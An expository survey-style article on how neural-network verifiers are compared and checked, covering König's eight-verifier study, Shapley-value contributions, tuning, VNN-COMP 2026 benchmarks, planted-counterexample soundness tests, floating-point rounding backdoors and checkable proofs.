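The developers of a new verifier choose its settings, the verifiers it is compared with and the networks used in the test, and each choice can favour the new method. Researchers with no stake in any of the tools can choose differently. Their comparisons show whether someone who downloads the verifier would see the gain, but rarely which part of it caused the gain, because verifiers differ in many parts at once.

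### Eight verifiers at their default settings

König criticises how developers usually evaluate their verifiers. They test on a few benchmarks, often created just to evaluate their own method, and often don't make clear how they chose the baselines. As a result, several developers have claimed that their verifier is the best, although nobody has compared these verifiers directly.

König compared eight complete verifiers, five that run on CPUs and three that use GPUs. Each had either finished in the top five of VNN-COMP in 2021 or 2022 or worked with DNNV, a program that translates networks and properties into the format each verifier expects. The 79 networks, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, came from published work on verification. König tested 100 images per network at a radius of 0.012 (about 3/255), allowing each verifier up to an hour per instance, and repeated the runs at eight other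 radii. König left every setting at its default, as a typical user would. The study took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

The table shows the results at radius 0.012 for the ReLU networks, with 2,500 instances per data set. The "only" columns count instances that no other verifier of the same hardware type solved.

| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST solved | MNIST only | CIFAR-10 solved | CIFAR-10 only |
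|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 23 | 307 | 0 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 26 | 915 | 119 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 18 | 76 | 8 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 16 | 841 | 31 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |

König concludes that the leading verifiers complement each other and that none is best in every case. The GPU results support this mainly when compared across data sets. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN solved 97% of the instances that any of the three GPU verifiers could solve, and on CIFAR-10, BaDNB solved 99%, so a second verifier would have added little on either data set. But BaDNB was the weakest of the three on MNIST, and α,β-CROWN, the best single verifier over both data sets, solved 87% of the instances that at least one of the three solved.

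The activation function also matters. On MNIST networks with the smooth tanh function, VeriNet solved 556 of 600 instances on a CPU, while α,β-CROWN solved 319 on a GPU. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 networks, VeriNet solved none and α,β-CROWN solved 497.

The CIFAR-10 results provide little evidence about tight bounds. Of the 2,364 ReLU instances that at least one GPU verifier solved, 2,262 had counterexamples and only 102 were proved robust. BaDNB solved 504 more instances than α,β-CROWN, and at least 402 of that lead would have come from counterexamples even if BaDNB had found all 102 proofs and α,β-CROWN none. Most of these networks are not robust at this radius, so a verifier that finds adversarial examples quickly does well even if its bounds are loose. On MNIST the proportions are reversed, with 2,180 proofs and 128 counterexamples.

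Many failures were unrelated to the verification methods. Neurify accepts images only as arrays with two or four dimensions, and most of the MNIST instances it failed to solve came from networks that use three. On CIFAR-10, each of the five CPU verifiers stopped because of an unsupported structure or an undefined error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 instances. Running the original programs instead of using DNNV might have avoided some of these errors, and König notes that DNNV's version of VeriNet lagged behind the original. These failures affect users with such networks, but they are not evidence against the verifiers' bounds.

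### What a verifier adds to the others

The "only" columns show each verifier's marginal contribution. Let V be a set of verifiers and s(V) the number of instances that at least one of them solves. The marginal contribution of verifier v is the number of instances lost by removing it:

MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v).

For a set of two verifiers, the marginal contributions are the two counts of discordant instances that McNemar's test compares.

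The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages v's contribution over every order in which one could assemble the set. For n verifiers there are n! orders, and

φ(v) = (1/n!) · (sum over all orders of the number of instances that v adds to the verifiers before it).

In an invented example, three verifiers run on ten instances, and none of them solves the tenth.

| Verifier | Instances it solves | Solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
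|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 7 | 7 | 1 | 3.83 |
| B | 1 to 6 | 6 | 0 | 2.83 |
| C | 1, 8, 9 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |

C solves half as many instances as B but contributes more to the set, because removing C reduces the number solved from nine to seven, while removing B changes nothing, since A solves everything that B does. A's Shapley value is the average number of instances it adds across the six orders in which the three verifiers can be added. A adds seven instances in the two orders where it comes first, six when only C comes before it, and one in each of the other three, for an average of 23/6, or about 3.83. A quicker way to get the same value is to give each solved instance one point and split it equally among the verifiers that solve it.

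The two measures rank C differently because they suit different situations. Someone who already runs A and B should go by the marginal contribution and add C, but a user who can run only one verifier should choose A, which solves the most instances. The Shapley value is a compromise for when it is unclear which other verifiers will be available. It is also above zero for two excellent verifiers that solve the same instances, whereas their marginal contributions can both be zero even though a good set needs one of them.

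König's results over all nine radii include similar cases. On the MNIST ReLU networks, Marabou solved 9,457 instances and VeriNet 15,800, but Marabou had the larger marginal contribution among the CPU verifiers, at 784 to VeriNet's 411. Marabou did comparatively well at large radii, where the other verifiers' performance dropped. Among the GPU verifiers, α,β-CROWN solved 18,955 instances with a marginal contribution of 6, while BaDNB solved 9,886 with a marginal contribution of 287. α,β-CROWN's marginal contribution was small because almost every instance it solved was also solved by at least one of the other two. It still had the highest Shapley value, because it solved the most instances.

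Running several verifiers on one instance takes time, so König also tested pairs of verifiers, giving each half the time limit. On MNIST, nnenum and VeriNet together solved 1,817 instances with 1,800 seconds each, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet alone with 3,600 seconds. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, compared with 915 for Neurify alone. These gains of 1% and 5% required no new method or extra computing time, and they are about as large as many that developers report for a new bound.

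A bug can also raise a verifier's marginal contribution. If the verifier wrongly reports a hard property as proved, no other verifier will confirm the proof, and the instance counts as a unique contribution. Unique proofs therefore need more checking than proofs on which several verifiers agree.

### Tuned by its developers or used as downloaded

In VNN-COMP, by contrast, developers see the benchmarks before they submit their tools and supply the settings themselves. The developers of the verifier NNV wrote that they tailored their approach to each benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026. The α,β-CROWN team keeps a separate copy of its program for reproducing the competition results and asks people to use the main version for everything else. König argues that both kinds of test are valid, since one shows what a verifier can do when experts configure it and the other shows what it does for most people.

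α,β-CROWN had won the 2022 competition, but in König's study it solved far fewer instances than BaDNB on the CIFAR-10 networks. The default settings may have hurt it, but tuning is only one possible explanation, because König also reports that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB returned several errors on these networks, most of them undefined.

NeuralSAT's developers say that their verifier needs no tuning and ran on the wide range of competition benchmarks without any. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, it solved 2,637 instances, 83% of the 3,164 solved by the winner, α,β-CROWN. The difference doesn't measure the value of tuning, because the two verifiers also use different methods.

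Tuning by hand is difficult because most verifiers have dozens of settings, and some also call an optimisation solver with many settings of its own. Automated configuration uses a program that tries many combinations on training instances, drops those that do badly and returns the best. The chosen settings then need testing on instances the search did not use. *Automated Algorithm Configuration of α,β-CROWN* (Kaulen and Hoos, 2026) applies this approach to the 2026 winner.

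Users can tune verifiers too, and a company that wants to certify one network on 10,000 images has good reason to do so. Tuned results are then the relevant ones. Whether tuning is worthwhile depends on the size of the job. Trying 50 combinations of settings on 20 instances with a limit of 100 seconds takes up to 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, which is a modest addition to 10,000 runs but far too much for 60. Tuned results also apply only to users who know which settings to change or have a program that finds them.

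Tuning is a bigger problem in comparisons between an old verifier and a new one if only the new one gets it. Suppose they solve these numbers of instances:

| | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Old verifier | 100 | 112 |
| New verifier | 106 | 115 |

A paper that compares the tuned new verifier with the untuned old one would report a gain of 15 instances. Most of that gain would come from tuning, since the new method adds six instances when neither verifier is tuned and three when both are.

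The developers' experiments suggest that this example is realistic. In Marabou, a small change to the depth setting cut the gain from lookahead branching on one benchmark from 17 instances to six. On the computer-systems benchmark, the slowest clipping variant in α,β-CROWN took 2.4 times as long as the fastest. The α,β-CROWN team states in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that a new framework cut running time by over 50%, which more than doubled the speed, when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a controller is stable. These figures come from different problems, so they show only that choosing the wrong variant of a method can affect running time about as much as adopting a new framework.

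### What a deliberately simple verifier can solve

The choice of instances in a benchmark matters as much as the settings. One indication of their difficulty is how many a basic verifier can solve. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered such a verifier, SuperSimple, in VNN-COMP 2026. It runs a gradient-based attack, then computes CROWN bounds, and finally optimises the slopes. It never splits, and it ran on a machine without a graphics processor. Ladner and colleagues report that it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 46%.

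SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. The table compares the two verifiers on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Proofs: SuperSimple | Proofs: α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples: SuperSimple | Counterexamples: α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 121 | 29 | 29 |
| CORA | 21 | 25 | 126 | 127 |
| Sentence classifiers | 161 | 418 | 662 | 662 |
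| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54 | 139 | 38 | 47 |
| Certified training | 0 | 27 | 11 | 11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 | 33 | 33 |

On the malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved one more instance than Vibecheck. A better bound can't gain much there, because bounds from 2018 and 2020 already prove almost every instance.

The CORA benchmark, named after the verifier whose team proposed it, hides gains in another way. It contains fully connected image classifiers and has a time limit of about 30 seconds. SuperSimple solved 81.7% of the 180 instances and the best verifiers 84.4%, a difference of five instances. Seven verifiers solved between 145 and 152. Most of the instances are easy for all seven, and the best two each left 28 unsolved. A new verifier could be much better than the current ones on problems of medium difficulty without this benchmark showing it.

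SuperSimple's zero proofs on CIFAR-100 are only weak evidence that simple bounds are useless on these networks. To make the benchmark harder, its developers had removed every image that plain CROWN could prove, so the first of SuperSimple's two bounding steps had nothing left to prove. The second step, optimising the slopes, could still have produced proofs but didn't, perhaps because the networks are large and the verifier ran without a graphics processor. TinyImageNet was filtered similarly, and SuperSimple found no proofs there either.

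Filtering is reasonable when the aim is to compare strong verifiers, because instances they all solve add computing time without helping to tell them apart. But it makes a gain look larger, as does choosing hard instances for the certified-training benchmark. If the filter removes 600 of 1,000 test images, 20 more proofs raise the share verified by five percentage points on the remaining 400, but raise certified accuracy on the full set by only two.

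### Benchmarks with no room left

α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 main-track benchmarks in 2026. Those benchmarks contain 2,166 instances, 64% of the total. A new verifier can be faster on them but can't solve more. On a benchmark of 60 instances from an aircraft taxiing controller, nine verifiers solved everything, while SuperSimple solved 15. That benchmark can still separate verifiers that split from one that does not, but it no longer ranks the best ones.

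In the other 11 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN left 209 instances unsolved, and five benchmarks account for 190 of them: vision transformers (77), CIFAR-100 (40), CORA (28), TinyImageNet (23) and certified training (22). A developer trying to show that a new verifier solves more instances than α,β-CROWN therefore has few benchmarks to choose from. Even a perfect verifier could gain only 6.2% of the main track.

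Very hard benchmarks can create large gains. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriStable, an extension of NeuralSAT that looks for neurons that become stable inside a subproblem, so the verifier never has to split them. In the paper's small example, one neuron's input initially ranges from −0.16 to 0.9. Linear programming raises the lower limit to 0, which makes the neuron stable, and the bound on the margin rises from −0.166 to −0.094. VeriStable also works on several branches in parallel and sometimes restarts the search to escape a poor sequence of splits.

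Duong and colleagues report that these changes together let VeriStable solve 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT, in tests on existing benchmarks and a new, harder one. A twelvefold gain is possible only if the old verifier solves at most a twelfth of the problems, or about 8%. The 2026 version of NeuralSAT solved 78% of the VNN-COMP main track, so a new verifier could solve at most 1.28 times as many problems there. The twelvefold figure therefore depends as much on the chosen problems as on the method. A gain in percentage points would be easier to compare with other results.

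### Making an old benchmark harder

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University argue that many benchmarks have become ineffective because their instances are too easy or too hard and their networks are too similar. Their program, ReluSplitter, makes harder instances from existing ones. It takes a network and a property and builds a network that computes the same function but has more unstable neurons, so the correct answer stays the same but is harder to verify.

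The small hand-worked network from the beginning can show how such a rewriting works. Its second neuron computes z₂ = x₁ + 2, which is always positive on the square where both inputs range from −1 to 1. Because every number is its positive part minus its negative part, an extra layer can compute the same value as

z₂ = 2 + ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁).

The function is unchanged for every input, but the network now has two more unstable neurons, since x₁ can take either sign.

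1. In the original network, CROWN gave a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin. With its standard slopes it now gives −1.5, because it has to relax the two new neurons as well.
2. Splitting on the sign of z₁ proved the original network robust. In the rewritten network, it leaves a bound of −0.5 in both cases.
3. Splitting each case again on the sign of x₁ makes the new neurons exact and completes the proof. The search now ends in four cases instead of two.

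The true minimum of the margin is still 0.5, so the added difficulty comes entirely from how the network is written.

VNN-COMP 2026 included 120 instances of this kind, a mix of older benchmark instances and rewritten versions with triple the time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120. NeuralSAT and the verifier ACT solved 108 each, PyRAT 94 and SuperSimple 52. The benchmark therefore separates the mid-ranked verifiers but is already too easy for the top two.

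Rewritten instances are a good test of how well a verifier handles unstable neurons, and developers can generate as many as they need. But nobody trains networks with such redundant neurons on purpose, and a verifier could include a step that finds and removes them. With that step, it might solve many more ReluSplitter instances without proving any more images robust on ordinary networks. A gain on this benchmark therefore needs supporting results from networks trained for a task.

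### How quickly a comparison dates

Independent comparisons take so long that some of the verifiers they test are out of date when the results appear. König's thesis dates from October 2025, but its study chose eight verifiers based largely on the 2021 and 2022 competitions. Only two of them, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, entered VNN-COMP 2026, where nnenum came eleventh of 13. Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, was built in two months with an AI coding assistant. The solved counts in König's tables are therefore no longer a guide to which verifier to choose, but the method for measuring what each verifier adds still applies.

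Verifiers' support for different layer types also changes quickly. A layer that causes an error in one version may work in the next, which can move hundreds of instances from "error" to "solved" without any improvement in the bounds. Comparisons stay useful for longer if they report errors, timeouts and memory failures separately, as König does. For example, nnenum ran out of memory on 746 MNIST instances with a 3 GB limit, but raising the limit to 30 GB mostly turned those failures into timeouts, so the memory limit had less effect than it first seemed.

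Hardware prices also affect the ranking. König compared CPU and GPU verifiers at equal cost, using Amazon's rental prices of $0.0464 an hour for a small CPU machine and $2.176 for one with a GPU. Because the GPU machine cost 46.9 times as much, the GPU verifiers got a time limit of about 77 seconds instead of an hour. They were still the most economical choice in many categories, but the CPU verifier Marabou had the largest marginal contribution of all eight verifiers on the MNIST ReLU networks over the full range of radii. König presents this analysis as an illustration because it depends on many assumptions, including the choice of machines. A different machine or rental price would change the time limit and therefore the number of instances each verifier solves.

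Such comparisons should become easier to repeat. Ladner and colleagues have published the software that runs the competition, so anyone with a suitable server can test verifiers under the same procedure. Their ideas for future competitions include less tuning and a set of benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

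## Tests of whether verifiers' answers are correct

The comparisons so far count every reported proof as correct, but a program that implements a sound method may still contain mistakes. If a mistake makes the bounds too tight, the verifier reports more proofs in less time, just as it would after a real improvement.

### A bug that looks like a tighter bound

The hand-worked network from the beginning shows how this happens. The input of its unstable neuron, z₁ = x₁ + x₂, ranges from −2 to 2. CROWN bounds the neuron from above with the line u(z − l)/(u − l), here 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2, and gets a margin of at least −0.5. Suppose a programmer forgets the "− l" in the numerator. The line drops to (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the bound becomes

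m ≥ (x₁ + 2) − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 0.5 = 1.5 + x₁/2 − x₂/2,

which is never below 0.5. The faulty verifier proves the property in one pass, while a correct one needs a split. Its answer even happens to be right, because the true minimum is 0.5.

If the score of class B changes from a₁ + 0.5 to 2a₁ + 0.5, the network still predicts A at (0, 0), by 2 to 0.5, and the faulty line again gives a lower bound of 0.5. But at (1, 1) class B wins by 4.5 to 3, so the verifier has certified a network that is not robust. An attack would find this corner immediately, but in a network with thousands of inputs it might miss such a point, and then nothing in the results would look wrong.

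Solved counts and run times cannot reveal a bound that is too tight to be valid. The false bound closes subproblems early, so the number of subproblems falls while the time for each stays the same, and McNemar's test counts the false proofs as wins for the new verifier. Developers are also less likely to notice this mistake than a bound that is too loose. A loose bound leaves more instances unsolved, which gives them a reason to look for the cause, but few people look for bugs when the results are good.

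One check that takes little compute is to run the network on sampled inputs and compare each neuron's value with the bounds the verifier computed for it. At (−1, −1) the neuron outputs 0, but the faulty line puts it at −1 or below, so the check exposes the bug even on the original network, where the property is true. The verifier ACT, from the University of New South Wales, includes a check of this kind, according to its team's description in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues. Passing the check doesn't prove that the bounds are correct, because the samples may miss the inputs where the bounds fail.

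### What the competition can catch

Nobody knows the true answer to most VNN-COMP instances in advance, so the competition credits a reported proof unless another tool submits a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. A tool that reports a proof it doesn't have therefore gains points on average if the chance of such a counterexample is below 1 in 16.

SobolBox, a 2026 entry by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, received credit for 204 proofs in the main track without proving anything, and was penalised on only two instances. It runs the network on many sampled inputs, uses optimisation to push the outputs to their extremes, and reports a property as proved if the range it has found contains no violation. Das calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Judging by the totals, α,β-CROWN proved all but one of the 204.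 The exception is on a benchmark of image generators, where SobolBox has nine credited proofs and α,β-CROWN has eight.

Sampling gives the right answer this often because most properties are true when a thorough search finds no violation. For the same reason, agreement between tools on ordinary benchmarks is weak evidence that any of them is sound. Some tools also share components, so one bug could lead several verifiers to the same false proof. SuperSimple computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, the library inside α,β-CROWN, and at least four of the 13 entries need the commercial solver Gurobi for some of their work.

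In the main track, eight of the 13 tools received a total of 1,135 penalties. The published tables count false proofs together with invalid or missing counterexamples, so the total is a poor measure of soundness. Agate, an early prototype, received 955 of them, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that processes them. The other five tools, Vibecheck, PyRAT, Bright, NNV and n2v (a Python successor to NNV), had no penalties.

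### Counterexamples planted in advance

A better test uses properties that are known to be false but that attacks cannot easily refute. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, create them by training counterexamples into the networks:

1. For half of the training examples, they draw a random perturbation and a random wrong class. The perturbation changes every input value by at least a set fraction of the radius, which keeps the planted point away from the original.
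2. One part of the training loss pushes the network to choose the wrong class at the planted point. This part falls to zero once the wrong class leads by a small amount. Without that cap the lead keeps growing, and attacks find the point more easily.
3. The other part is adversarial training. An attack searches around every example, and the network learns to classify whatever the attack finds correctly.
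4. After training, a stronger attack searches again. They discard every planted example where this attack succeeds, and every one where the planted point did not become a real counterexample.

The two parts of the loss conflict because correcting the network at one perturbation can undo the intended result at another. Convergence was difficult until each training step also reused the perturbations from several recent rounds. The other half of the examples have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every property in the benchmark is false.

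The result is 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. They include fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, with three activation functions. Zhou, Shen and colleagues found bugs in three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Huan Zhang, a co-author, co-leads the α,β-CROWN team, so he was reporting faults in his own team's program.

Passing the test is weaker evidence that a verifier is correct than failing it is that the verifier has a bug. A verifier fails only if it reports a proof, so one whose bounds are too loose for these networks will pass whatever bugs it has. Finding the planted point doesn't show that a verifier's bounds are right. A verifier that reported no false proofs on all 206 instances could still have a false-proof rate of up to 1.4% on instances like these (at 95% confidence, treating them as independent). Errors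 from real bugs are not independent, because a bug that affects a single layer type may cause none on most networks and many on a few.

VNN-COMP 2026 included a smaller version with two networks and 60 instances, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team.

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 530 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 440 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 210 |
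| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 140 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | −930 |

SuperSimple, a basic attack, found none of the hidden counterexamples, although it found most counterexamples elsewhere in the main track. Stronger searches did much better, and α,β-CROWN found 45. Its developers knew how the benchmark was built, which may have helped.

α,β-CROWN answered all 60 instances, and one answer drew a penalty. If it had returned "unknown" there, it would have scored 590 points instead of 440 and come first on the benchmark. The penalty did not change the overall result. Without it, α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck in the main track would have grown from about 65 points to about 93, on a scale where the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The tables do not show whether the wrong answer was a false proof or an invalid counterexample. This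 matters for the verifier's reputation, since only a false proof would mean that its bounds or its search had failed.

Ladner and colleagues list using known answers as an idea for future competitions, which implies the 2026 scoring did not use them. A tool that claimed a false proof on an instance with a planted counterexample would then have lost points only if some tool found the counterexample. α,β-CROWN alone found 45 counterexamples, so few such proofs can have gone unpenalized.

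### Logic puzzles with known answers

The correct answers in SAT ReLU, a benchmark proposed by Edoardo Manino, come from logic instead of training. It contains 100 random 3-SAT problems, half of them solvable, with 2 to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses. Manino turns each problem into a network with one hidden layer, using building blocks from the hardness proof by Katz and colleagues. The first output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy every clause, and the second rises above 0 if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample is therefore a solution to the 3-SAT problem, so a verifier's reported proof is false if the problem is solvable.

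In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. PyRAT solved 89 without an error. CORA solved 99 and received one penalty, while SuperSimple solved 65 and received 14. SuperSimple's method is sound in theory, so its penalties may well come from bad counterexamples. A gradient search can easily stop at 0.001 instead of 0, at a point that doesn't solve the puzzle. The tables do not separate the two kinds of error.

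SAT ReLU contains only fully connected ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, so a perfect score on it does not show that a verifier handles convolutions, residual connections or attention correctly. NeuralSAT made no mistakes on SAT ReLU but received eight penalties on the planted counterexamples and 86 on the sentence classifiers.

### Two hundred proofs out of two hundred

The largest disputed gain in the 2026 results is on two small vision transformers. The benchmark has 200 CIFAR-10 images with a radius of 1/255, and six verifiers received credit for proofs:

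| Verifier | Proofs |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

ACT's lead of 77 images is larger than the 63 that three successive improvements to β-CROWN gained on seven small networks with 1,400 images. If the proofs are correct, ACT is the biggest advance of the year.

ACT's answers on this benchmark may be correct. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had removed every image on which an attack with 1,000 random starts found a counterexample. No competitor found one on the remaining images either, so all 200 properties could be true. ACT is also a strong verifier on some other benchmarks. For example, it proved 90 instances on the rewritten networks from ReluSplitter, while NeuralSAT proved 84.

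But ACT did much worse on other image classifiers and on SAT ReLU. It proved 35 instances on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and only one of SAT ReLU's 50 unsolvable puzzles. On a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits, it proved all 64 true properties but received a penalty on seven of the eight false ones. ACT may have reported nearly everything as proved, or it may have submitted seven invalid counterexamples.

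Zhou, Shen and colleagues recount that Marabou reported proving every instance in the 2023 version of a vision-transformer benchmark, and that no participant could refute any of them. The organisers later found these results unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. The benchmark's proposers now warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, because filtering removed most instances with counterexamples. In the CIFAR-100 benchmark, they kept some instances with counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to catch false proofs.

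Ladner and colleagues list ACT's result without comment, and the published results do not settle whether it is correct. A single valid counterexample would refute it. ACT did not enter the 2026 version of SoundnessBench, which contains no transformers. An obvious next step would be to run ACT on the transformers with planted counterexamples in the original version. ACT's result had little effect on the leading places, although without it α,β-CROWN would have scored 100 on this benchmark instead of 61.5, and Vibecheck about 90 instead of 55.5.

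### Rounding errors in the verifier and in the network

A verifier can also give a false proof without any programming mistake, because of the same rounding that can make its results vary between runs. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 changes nothing. Suppose the last step of a network computes the margin

m = 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 − 0.5.

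The result depends on how the computer carries out the sum:

| Calculation | Margin |
|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 0.5 |
| 32-bit, from left to right | −0.5 |
| 32-bit, large numbers cancelled first | 0.5 |
| 32-bit intervals, from left to right | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| 32-bit intervals, large numbers cancelled first | exactly 0.5 |

Reversing every sign in the formula makes the true margin −0.5, but a verifier that adds from left to right in 32 bits gets 0.5 and reports a false proof. The usual remedy is sound rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the fourth row, the sum 16,777,217 becomes an interval from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218, and the final interval contains the exact answer.

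Sound rounding makes bounds looser. In the fourth row, the bounds no longer prove a true property, although in ordinary networks each rounding step widens an interval far less than this. Sound rounding may also restrict which hardware a verifier can use. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for their verifier on ordinary processors, and use graphics processors to scale to large networks. Comparing a verifier that uses sound rounding with one that doesn't therefore puts the sound one at a disadvantage.

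Rounding matters most for proofs that barely succeed, which are common because a verifier doesn't need to tighten a bound further once it is positive. If five new proofs all rely on lower bounds around 0.000001, doing the additions in a slightly different order might invalidate them. Developers could report how many of their additional proofs still hold when the lower bound must be at least 0.0001.

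*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes two attacks on these weaknesses, both from 2021. Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the integer-programming solver that some complete verifiers use. Verifiers with sound bound propagation do not have this weakness. Jia and Rinard exploited differences in precision between the verifier and the deployed network, so their attack fails when the two use the same precision.

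Szász and colleagues argue that even perfect verification of the mathematical network is not enough. The program that people run differs from that network because it rounds, and on parallel hardware the order of its additions can vary from run to run. In the table above, a verifier that starts by cancelling the large numbers proves a margin of exactly 0.5, which is correct for the mathematical network, but a computer that adds from left to right gets −0.5. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help unless the deployed network also used exact arithmetic.

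They turn this gap into a backdoor. Their networks contain calculations like the one above, which detect the precision or the order of additions on the machine running the network. The network changes its predictions in the chosen environment, whatever the input, and behaves normally elsewhere. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

Interval arithmetic would cover the deployed network's results if the verifier had the orders of addition that give the lowest and highest sums. Those orders are hard to find because there are so many possibilities. Ten numbers can be added in pairs in 34,459,425 ways, even if a + b and b + a count as one, and a single neuron in an image classifier may add thousands of numbers. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as a possible solution, since its rounding errors have a known limit.

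Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network. For *NeuroCodeBench*, Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) wrote 32 networks as C programs, with 607 properties whose correct answers they knew. Sixteen of the networks have a single input, and they tested each of these on every 32-bit value between −2 and 3, about 2.15 billion inputs. The same test on a network with two inputs would need more than 10¹⁸ runs. Six leading verifiers for ordinary software all gave a large share of wrong answers, probably partly because they only partially support C's mathematical functions.

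These attacks only work if someone designs the network to deceive the verifier, so they are a serious concern for a buyer who receives a network and a certificate from a stranger. They matter less for comparing two verifiers on honestly trained networks, because the gap between the mathematical network and the deployed one is the same for both.

### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints within a small tolerance, so a true property could be judged false. The hand-worked network is robust at every radius below 1.5. At a radius of 1.49995, the smallest margin is 0.00005, so the property holds. But if inputs may exceed the radius by 0.0001, then x₁ = −1.50005 is allowed, and it counts as a counterexample because the margin there is −0.00005. One tool could then prove the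 property while another refuted it, and both answers would be correct under the rules.

In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input. They run each submitted input through a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and check the outputs. Ladner and colleagues describe two grades of valid counterexample:

- If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points and overrules any tool that claimed a proof.
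- If they miss a violation by at most 0.0001, it still earns full points but cannot overrule a proof.

On the small network with a radius of 1.49995, a tool that submits the input (−1.49995, 0) would now get full points, because the margin of 0.00005 is within the tolerance. A tool that proves the property would also get full points, so contradictory answers can still both score. However, a correct proof is no longer penalised when another tool submits an input that almost violates the property. The organisers acknowledge that their reference program also rounds, so a result very close to the boundary may depend on which version of it they chose.

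### Proofs that another program can check

The competition requires evidence from a tool that claims a counterexample, but not from one that claims a proof. A proof-producing verifier supplies the missing evidence by recording the steps of its proof in a form that a separate, much simpler program can check.

For the hand-worked network at radius 1, such a proof could split on the sign of z₁, as before, and show with a short calculation that the margin is at least 0.5 in each case.

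The checker only confirms that the cases are complete and that the arithmetic in each is right, and it can use exact fractions. It does not have to decide which neuron to split or search for good slopes and multipliers. It would also have caught the programming mistake from the start of this section. The faulty proof depends on the claim that ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 for z between −2 and 2. At z = −2 the left side is 0 and the right side is −1, so the checker rejects the proof, even on the network where the answer was correct.

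The extra work grows with the search, because every closed subproblem and every cutting plane needs its own justification. If each justification stores 1,000 four-byte multipliers, a search with a million closed subproblems produces a 4-gigabyte proof. Exact arithmetic is also much slower than the 32-bit calculations of a graphics processor. A bound that is positive only because of rounding will fail the check, and the verifier then has to tighten it.

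Tighter bounds could be more valuable for producing checkable proofs than in an ordinary speed comparison. On the stability benchmark lsnc, complete clipping saved α,β-CROWN little time but cut the number of subproblems by a factor of 27. A proof from that search would have far fewer cases to store and check, although it would also have to justify the clipped ranges in each case.

Checking proofs would replace searching for adversarial images as the way to test a disputed gain. ACT's team could submit 200 proof files, and a checker would accept or reject each one. Other researchers would have to trust only the checker and how it parses the network and the property, instead of the whole verifier, its solver and its graphics code. The proofs would still be about the mathematical network, so the gap between that network and the deployed one would remain.

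Zhou, Shen and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing systems are limited to particular verifiers, so they can't be used to test most other tools. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

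## What an extra certificate is worth: accuracy, training and computing cost

A new verifier whose proofs are all correct may still add only a few certificates, need hours of computing for each, or work only on networks too inaccurate to use. Certified accuracy can rise by at most the share of images still undecided. For the six image classifiers from VNN-COMP 2026, that limit ranges from about 1.3 percentage points for the two CIFAR-10 networks at radius 8/255 to 14.3 for the wide network at 2/255.

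Gains look larger on the 60 hard instances that the competition took from α,β-CROWN's runs on these networks. Ladner and colleagues report that Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, sorted each network's instances by run time and drew two that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100, three that took 100 to 1,000, and three that timed out. Only the timeouts can add to certified accuracy, because α,β-CROWN already solves the others within the 1,000-second limit.

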